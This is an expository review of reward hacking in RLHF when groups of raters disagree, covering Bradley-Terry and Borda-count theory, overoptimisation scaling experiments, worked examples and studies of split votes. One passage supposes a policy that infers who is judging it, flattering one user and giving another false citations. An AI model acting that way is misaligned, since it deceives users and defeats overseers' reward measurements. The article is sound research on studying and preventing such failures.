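# Reward hacking when groups of raters disagree

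## Reward models trained on many people's judgements, and what counts as hacking them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. People, usually called raters, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these picks to score any answer. Developers then train the language model further to give answers that score well.

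Sometimes that training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual accounts assume there is a true reward that an observer could check the result against. But raters often want different things, and then it is unclear what to check the result against.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on good example answers to produce the reference policy. (In this literature, a policy is a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x.) Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt.

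To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The reward function is trained to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of each comparison and y_l the loser. The reward model is normally a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

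The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. The formula also has no term for the rater. A pooled reward model, which is fitted to everyone's picks without a record of who made which, in effect treats a thousand raters as one person who sometimes makes random mistakes.

The next step trains the policy π against this reward, with a charge for straying from the reference policy:

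maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the reference policy did. The number β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt, β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is largest when π equals π*, where the KL term is zero. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential in its reward. If one response scores 2 points above another, its relative odds grow about 7-fold when β is 1 and 55-fold when β is 0.5. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, but the objective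 is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) gives it as the one behind PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms.

Best-of-n is a cruder method that doesn't change the model's weights. The policy generates n responses, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of the selected responses' distribution from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and only about 10 for 60,000.

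In 2026 developers score mathematics and code largely with automatic checkers and use learned rewards where no checker exists. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for instance, describes a reward model, trained on preference pairs, that compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and a model judge that grades research reports against a rubric. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains rubric-based judges to rank responses in the same order as people did.

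### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring reward hacking is expensive when human opinion is the standard of truth, because every stage of training needs new raters. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, or gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and used their scores as the proxy reward. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and recorded the gold and proxy scores throughout.

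The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed for a while, flattened and then fell. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/2b. Under reinforcement learning it followed d(a − b·log d). The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their training settings.

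The models are from the GPT-3 era, but the design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. They found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the root by only about a quarter. Their theory also implies that the KL budget, which limits how far a policy can move, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimising beyond that budget risks fitting the proxy's mistakes.

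The design has an obvious gap for studying disagreement, because a gold reward model represents one judge with one set of tastes. Aouad and colleagues ran a version with noisy labels, drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped a third of the labels. But that noise scatters around a single reward function and averages out as comparisons accumulate, whereas the opposite wishes of two groups do not. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation: their setting captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but misses any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

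### Whose reward is the true one?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its reward counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1. The definition is symmetrical, so it doesn't designate either function as the true reward. It is also very strict, because when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank every policy identically.

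The theorem can be applied to two groups of people by substituting one group's preferences for the proxy and the other's for the truth. Unless the groups rank all policies alike, or one group is indifferent between all of them, some change of policy pleases one group and hurts the other. Practically every pooled reward is hackable by this strict test, so the test is useless for telling good training from bad.

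*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more usable definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, so that it starts out as a reasonable proxy. Hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's RLHF test, where a larger reward model again stood in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, and training with the best-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The paper's traffic simulation is closer to the present subject, because the average improved while one group was left worse off. The proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

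The researchers in that simulation could use total commuting time as the single true objective, but with human raters somebody has to choose one. Liu and colleagues list average utility, a subgroup's utility, personalised utility and a robust aggregate as candidates, where utility is how much a response is really worth to a person. They regard this choice as a more basic problem than fitting richer models. Three measures are enough for most judgements about hacking: the average utility of everyone, the utility of whichever group is worst off, and each group's own utility, which gives a separate result for every group.

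An invented example shows how far they can diverge. People ask a chat model for comments on their short stories. Its answers are muddled (worth 0 to everyone), clear and polite (worth 2 to everyone), or clear and full of jokes at the writer's expense. Group A, 70% of users, loves the jokes and values these answers at 5. Group B finds them insulting and values them at −3. The reference policy gives the three kinds of answer 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. Assume that the pooled reward model has learned the average utilities perfectly, so its rewards are 0, 2 and 2.6. (A Bradley-Terry fit to mixed groups actually learns something closer to a Borda count, the share of rival responses that a response would beat.) With these rewards, the formula for the optimal policy gives the following results.

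| Policy | Share of joking answers | Average utility | Group A | Group B (worst off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 15% | 1.87 | 2.23 | 1.03 |
| β = 0.5 | 27% | 2.13 | 2.77 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.25 | 55% | 2.33 | 3.65 | −0.75 |
| β near 0 | 100% | 2.60 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

No policy in the table is hacking if we measure average utility. By the worst-off group's utility, light optimisation helps because it removes the muddled answers, but from β = 0.5 onwards the policy is hacking. It meets both of Laidlaw and colleagues' conditions. The pooled reward correlates with group B's utility at about 0.47 under the reference policy, so it was a fair proxy for B before training broke the correlation. Group B's utility rises and then falls, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, although here the reward model contains no error.

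The same training is a success for group A and hacking for group B if it is judged by each group's own utility. This yardstick can also give a different result from the worst-off group's utility. Suppose the developer notices the problem and moves the model from joking answers only to polite answers only. The worst-off group's utility rises from −3 to 2, which is an improvement, but group A's falls from 5 to 2. None of the three yardsticks is technically the correct one, but a claim that a policy has hacked a pooled reward cannot be tested until the person making it specifies which one they are using. The exception is a failure that everyone dislikes, such as a policy that drifts into nonsense.

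### Missing data and lasting disagreement

A canteen cook deciding whether to put coriander in the soup asks four people. Two like it and two can't stand it. The cook's best guess is that 50% of the canteen likes coriander, but four replies are too few to make that estimate reliable. After four hundred replies, again evenly divided, the best guess is still 50%, but it is now accurate to within about five percentage points.

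The doubt that shrank between the fourth reply and the four hundredth is estimation uncertainty, which statisticians often call epistemic. The split that remained is preference variation, often called aleatoric. In a reward model, estimation uncertainty is high for thinly covered responses, where there are few judgements of similar responses. Preference variation is high for contested responses, which some groups like and others dislike no matter how much data is collected. A single score cannot separate the two, since a middling reward may mean that raters are indifferent, that half of them object strongly, or that the training data contains hardly anything similar.

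The two can also occur together. If only a dozen of the four hundred replies came from the night shift, the cook knows the canteen's overall opinion fairly well but barely knows the night shift's.

Some common statistical corrections blur the distinction further. Liu and colleagues describe a family of models that multiply the reward difference by a reliability factor for each rater. These models assume one reward for everybody, so a rater who consistently wants the opposite of the majority is classed as careless or perverse. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, is built on the opposite assumption and records who its 1,500 participants from 75 countries are, so that researchers can study their differences as findings in their own right.

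A group can be harmed in three ways, and more data helps with only some of them. First, the pooled target may be wrong for that group from the start, as it was for Group B in the jokes example. The reward model in that example was already perfect, so more comparisons would have changed nothing.

The reward may also be too high where there is little data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Even a reward model that is accurate on average can fail on these outputs, because maximisation selects the responses it scores too highly. More judgements of such outputs would help, and small groups of raters are the most likely to have supplied too few.

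The remaining route to reward hacking requires a policy that can infer from the conversation who is judging it. If one user rewards flattery and another never checks citations, the policy can flatter the first and give the second false citations, while behaving well with everyone else. This may barely change overall averages, and it raises the affected users' own ratings, so neither measure is a reliable way to detect it. Each group's utility therefore has to mean what a response is worth to its members, which may be less than the rating they gave it.

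## What one reward model learns when groups disagree

In the jokes example, we assumed that a pooled reward model learns each response's average utility. A model fitted to comparisons often learns something else, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a model learns instead in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

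### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context means anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. The main example here is the rater's identity. Another is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, when developers merge the two kinds of comparisons without labeling them.

The function u(a, z) gives the utility of response a in hidden context z. A rater in context z picks the response with the higher utility, or picks at random if the utilities are equal. The reward model's training data don't include z, so it can learn only from p(a, b), the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. The set-up also covers raters who make random mistakes, because z can include a random error in each judgement.

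Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda counts when data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. The Borda count is a rule from voting theory. Here it means a response's average share of wins against all responses, counting a comparison against itself as half a win.

The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any one reward makes the recorded picks more probable. For the logistic formula, this means that every response a satisfies

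Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

Both sums run over all responses c, including a itself, which adds one half to each side. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted rewards predict for a, and the right side is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. Let G(t) = Σ_c σ(t − r(c)), which is the same function for every response and increases with t. Since G(r(a)) is proportional to a's Borda count, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The researchers also add a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a best fit exists. This adds another increasing term to G, so the argument still holds.

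The fitted model therefore matches each response's total number of wins, but it may mispredict individual pairings because a single list of rewards generally can't reproduce the choices of several groups with different rewards.

### The college-aid example

To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

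Suppose that 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Silence is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning the grant is then better on average, with a utility of 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour silence. With only two responses, the reward model matches that share exactly by scoring silence higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

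The table shows what happens when the reference policy mentions the grant half the time and developers train it on this reward. The table sets the reward for telling at 0.

| Policy | Chance of telling | Fitted reward | Average utility | Low-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 5.00 | −0.50 |
| β = 1 | 20% | 1.11 | 0.24 | 2.00 | −0.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 5.9% | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
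| β = 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.38 | 0.005 | 0.04 | −0.004 |

Optimisation does harm from the first step, without the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. The proxy ranks the only two responses in the wrong order, so no value of β gives a better average than leaving the policy unchanged. A stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping only reduces the damage. In a real chatbot, the damage could be hard to notice. The same training removes answers that everyone dislikes, so low-income students might rate the chatbot more highly overall even as it stops mentioning the grant.

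At β = 1 the policy mentions the grant 20% of the time, which is also the low-income share of raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains why. For models that choose between two responses, with utilities that are linear in a fixed set of features, it proves that pooled RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. Lowering β below 1 moves the policy from this random choice towards always choosing the response that the majority prefers.

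### What comparisons leave out

A second formula in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper shows why the low-income students count for so little. The Borda count of a response is the average, over raters, of the share of responses that each rater values less, with ties counting half. Each rater therefore contributes a rank between 0 and 1, however strongly they feel. Telling has a rank of 0.25 for high-income raters and 0.75 for low-income raters, so its Borda count is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, against 0.65 for silence. These numbers would not change if the grant were worth 1,000 to a low-income student instead of 10. The researchers point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

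Random mistakes carry some information about strength of feeling, because people make more of them when they care less. If all the students choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, high-income students pick the grant answer 27% of the time and low-income students almost always pick it. The grant answer's share of wins rises from 20% to 42%, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.34, but silence still gets the higher reward. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a more extreme example. If 70% of users gain 1 from a response and 30% lose some larger amount, the pooled fit favours the response no matter how large that loss is. They also prove that, when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, pooled fitting learns a weighted average of the raters' preferences that gives the least weight to the raters with the most predictable choices.

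Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if raters' deviations from each response's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition also holds. A response with a higher average then has the same distribution of utilities, shifted upwards, so it does at least as well against every other response. In the college-aid example, the deviations don't follow the same distribution. Nobody deviates on silence, whereas the deviations on telling are −2.2 for most students and +8.8 for the rest. Contested responses generally have wider deviations than bland ones, so the guarantee tends to fail for the responses that matter most here.

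Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator requires only that raters' deviations from the average be symmetric. It trains the reward model to predict which response in each pair most raters prefer, regardless of the size of the majority. In tests on simulated users calibrated to real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still choose silence in the college-aid example, because the deviations there are lopsided.

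Pooled fitting can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' counterexample, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. The majority favours the response with the higher average in each pair, since 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Yet b has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because it beats c so often.

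No other way of fitting the same data can solve the problem in general. Suppose all raters value silence at 0, half value some answer at 3, and the other half value it at −1. The answer's average utility is 1. If the two values are instead 1 and −3, the average is −1. The answer wins half of its comparisons in both cases, so the data are identical, and any method must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in at least one.

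Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility this can lose. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(s × the difference in utility), so s measures how closely choices follow utilities. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (s/2)(1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ). For s = 5, at which a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, the bound is about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound. It trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time over any other policy that the KL limit allows. Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under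 Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that its distortion is at most twice the bound.

A KL limit can make RLHF far worse. Suppose that almost all comparisons involve a popular response c, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. The reward model then ranks a and b by how often each beats c, even if people would rank them differently against each other. For example, with s = 10, suppose that 2 users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two responses at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Those 2 users are just enough to make b beat c more often than a does. The KL limit keeps the policy too close to the reference policy to produce c, so it produces b, with an average utility of 0.0002, when a would have given 0.1. This failure requires a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the reference policy produces. The researchers left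 open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

These are worst cases, and some evidence suggests they are unusual. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences in four datasets: kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems, and 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. They generally did not find the pattern in the college-aid example, where a small group feels strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. Following a randomly chosen rater lost only a limited share of the best possible average welfare. But pooled RLHF left some people in the chatbot data worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers also had to infer strength of feeling from how consistently people chose, so a student who always picks the grant answer looks much the same whether it is worth 10 or 1,000.

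### Reward hacking or a badly chosen target?

The argument for calling the college-aid result reward hacking is that the company wanted a helpful chatbot and used a reward fitted to customers' opinions as a proxy for helpfulness. Training then raised the proxy and lowered the average benefit to customers. The two rewards are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, and in this example every change of policy that raises one lowers the other. The company cannot easily reply that the policy hit its target, because nobody there chose to rank answers by Borda count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that developers often give partial reasons or none for how they select raters and combine their judgements. On this view, the voting rule that the company adopted unintentionally with its loss function is another flaw in the proxy.

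The case against calling this reward hacking is that the policy found no loophole. The reward model reproduced the customers' choices perfectly, and training made the more popular choice more common. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this reward as a proxy, since its correlation with average utility under the reference policy is −1. They discuss a policy trained on the true reward with its sign reversed, and argue that this is not hacking because the reversed reward was never a good proxy. If the company had held a vote and followed the 80%, critics might have called the decision unfair, but they would probably not have called it hacking.

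This one question is better described as a case of a badly chosen target. That description also points to the right remedies, since the company has to change whom it asks, what it asks them, or how it combines the answers.

The conclusion can change when we consider all the questions the chatbot answers. Low-income students probably want the same answers as everyone else to most questions, so the pooled reward may start out as a fair proxy for their utility. If they then lose more on financial aid questions than they gain on others, the policy has hacked the reward in a way that harms them, as it did with group B in the jokes example.

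### Training without a reward model, and what rater information buys

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method reads the formula for the optimal policy backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, the difference in reward between two responses must be

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy itself to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that, with enough data, DPO still favors the responses with the highest Borda counts, multiplying their probabilities by the largest factors. In this count, each rival is weighted by how often it appears in the comparisons.

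The result therefore depends on how developers choose the pairs, even with unlimited data. In the jokes example, suppose people always pick the answer they value more. If the three kinds of answer appear equally often, joking answers have a Borda count of 0.63 and polite ones 0.60. If people's preferences stay the same but the pairs come from the reference policy, which rarely jokes, the counts are 0.69 and 0.74, and polite answers rank first. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using estimated preferences for groups with different political leanings. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136.

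Pooled training can also steer a policy away from contested responses. In another of their examples, one group loves long summaries, a second loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. DPO still favours the medium ones, because a response that nobody hates can win more comparisons than one that a third of people love.

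The researchers take average utility as the right target for a single policy, partly because comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change how a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks responses, but it can change the ranking under a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off group, because it can change which group is worst off.

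They proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average utility, and then asked how much information about raters would be enough. A little helps. Suppose the data link pairs of comparisons made by the same person, without naming the person. Developers can then estimate how much the reward difference Δ between two responses varies from rater to rater, and use a better approximation to the share of wins:

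E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

Here Δ̄ is the average difference and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO effectively omits the second term. In a small simulation with three groups, DPO favoured a middle position, while the corrected version moved to the two outer positions, which had the highest average utility.

If every group labels every pair, developers can correctly recover the average utility from the unanimous votes. Suppose a panel of four high-income students and one low-income student judges the grant answer, each choosing with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The odds of a unanimous vote for telling against a unanimous vote for silence are the product of the five students' individual odds, e⁻⁴ × e¹⁰ = e⁶. Taking the logarithm and dividing by five gives the average utility, 1.2. However, only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, and Shirali and colleagues proved that,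 with more than three groups, any direct training method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every split vote.

The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B, with three artificial groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. They simulated votes on each pair until the groups agreed, so the gains don't account for the cost of collecting that many labels from people. Their more practical suggestion is to fit a reward model for each group and average the scores.

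Existing data often lack even the simpler kind of information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many times the same user must repeat a comparison before the average ranking can be recovered. It cites a January 2024 dataset used for a public leaderboard of chat models, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

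### Raters who misreport their preferences

The discussion so far assumes that raters are honest, but a Borda count may give them a reason to misrepresent their preferences. A rater can help a favourite answer by ranking its main rival below answers the rater considers worse.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer formal answers to casual ones, 45% prefer casual ones, and everybody ranks garbled answers last. If each answer's score is the sum of its shares of wins against the other two, formal answers score 1.55, casual ones 1.45 and garbled ones 0. If the casual camp pretends to prefer garbled answers to formal ones, the formal score drops to 1.10 and casual answers win. If the formal camp then pretends to prefer garbled answers to casual ones, formal answers win again with 1.10, but garbled answers score 1.00, ahead of casual ones at 0.90. A policy that started with equal shares of the three and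 trained on these final scores as its reward at β = 1 would give garbled answers about a third of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that raters gain nothing by lying when honest raters always pick the response they prefer and the trained model chooses between two responses in proportion to the votes each received. Once honest choices are noisy, raters can gain by exaggerating. In the noisy version of the college-aid example, high-income students pick silence only 73% of the time because they don't care much. If they pretended to care and always picked it, the reward gap in favour of silence would grow from 0.34 back to 1.39. The low-income students could not counter this, because they already pick the grant answer almost every time.

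Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods designed for diverse raters and found that raters could manipulate these too. In their worst case, one rater who disagrees with all the others exaggerates a preference about something that matters to nobody, and average utility falls from near its maximum to almost zero. They also proved that, with k raters, any method under which nobody can gain by lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

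One way around this is to reward honesty directly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting workers' influence or pay over time so that truthful workers gain more of either. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments and accept approximate protection against lying. Their method fits a separate reward function to each rater, takes the median of each coefficient, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate that fits the data. A rater who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, and under certain assumptions the remaining gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. But the median also ignores how strongly honest raters feel. In the college-aid example, the median utility of mentioning the grant is −1, so this method would also choose silence.

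## How much raters disagree, and how real reward models score contested answers

The students and joke-lovers in the earlier examples are imaginary. Measuring how often real raters disagree requires datasets that keep every vote, and for years public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or gave only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two of these datasets. Others have since compared reward models with the choices of demographic groups and looked at which answers raters get to choose from. This work describes the votes and scores a policy would learn from, but it does not show on its own that a trained policy exploits disagreement.

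### Split votes in two datasets

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, mostly to prompts from real chatbot users. Four raters judged each pair, either calling it a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of two points or more between the two responses as a significant preference.

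Zhang and colleagues call a pair of responses diverging if its raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs, raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

These figures don't mean that opinion was evenly divided. Even if 90% of people preferred the same response in every pair, 34% of four-person panels would not be unanimous. Four votes also can't show whether a dissenter has different tastes or misread the answer, and the reasons for the splits matter more than how many there are.

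To find those reasons, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | Gold or silver necklace as a gift, answered in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
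| Format | Two ways of laying out a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | A request to pretend to be a database server, answered with a self-description or a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of *Jabberwocky* | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without naming a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
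| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Ability | A garbled sum, which one response attempts and the other calls impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a hostile question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mathematical answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

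More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters of taste, such as length or complexity, or different readings of an unclear prompt. Most of these disagreements seem to come from different preferences. Someone who wants 53 words about necklaces and someone who wants 356 would still disagree if a developer collected more votes. Unclear prompts are a milder problem because the chatbot could ask the user what they meant.

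However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and because they used existing votes, they could not ask raters whether they would choose the same way again. The categories also describe differences between individuals, which may not match differences in age, country or religion.

### Decisive scores for divided raters

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B. They trained some on one majority label per pair and others on every vote. The table shows the average probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the response with the higher reward would win. A probability of 0.5 means the two rewards are equal. In agreed pairs, no rater opposed the majority's choice. In tied pairs, most raters called the responses equal.

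| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tied | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, diverging pairs got about the same margins as agreed pairs, and the pairs that divided raters most sharply got the largest margins. On HelpSteer2, the margins for diverging pairs were slightly smaller. The researchers also trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the 1-to-5 scores directly. Using combined scores, it separated the two responses by 0.81 points on agreed pairs, 0.71 on diverging pairs and 0.83 on the most sharply diverging ones.

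The differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves. The calculation always uses whichever response the model scores higher, so the result can't fall below 0.5, and random scatter in the scores pushes it upwards. This may partly explain why even tied pairs come out well above 0.5.

A language model acting as a judge was also decisive when raters disagreed. With a common judging prompt, it named a winner rather than a tie in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed pairs, but in only 42.6% of tied pairs. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed pairs, but the rate was 65.0% where raters had significant preferences on both sides.

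The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When raters had disagreed over prompts from a dataset of harmful requests, and one response complied while the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test on unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. Using this judge as a reward would tend to train a model to stop asking for clarification, even though asking is a reasonable way to handle a prompt that people interpret differently.

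### Why a split vote does not shrink the margin

In theory, contested pairs should get small margins. With only two responses, an even vote gives a margin of zero, a three-to-one vote gives about 1.1, and a unanimous vote pushes the margin up without limit.

Majority labels remove much of this information before training starts, since a three-to-one vote and a four-to-zero vote produce the same label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on all the votes lowered the average MultiPref probability from 0.76 to 0.65, with similar drops for agreed and diverging pairs.

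The theory also assumes many votes on every pair, but a real reward model has to score pairs that nobody has voted on, so it must estimate the margin from the text. If it can't predict which pairs will divide raters, it gives contested pairs the same margin as similar-looking pairs that raters agree on.

Suppose the more detailed answer wins 90% of the votes in half of all pairs and 60% in the other half. A reward model that could distinguish the two halves would learn margins of 2.20 and 0.41. A model that detects only the extra detail would learn a margin of 1.10 for both, because detail wins 75% of votes overall. Training on majority labels from panels of three would raise this margin to 1.45, since a majority vote turns 60% support into a 65% chance of winning and 90% support into 97%. Even with the 1.10 margin learned from individual votes, training a policy at β = 0.5 would multiply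 the relative odds of the detailed answer by 9 in the contested half, compared with 2.25 for the correct margin.

In this example people's tastes really differ, and the reward model is also wrong about how much. More votes would not remove that difference, but they might help correct the model's error if the text contained clues that the model could learn.

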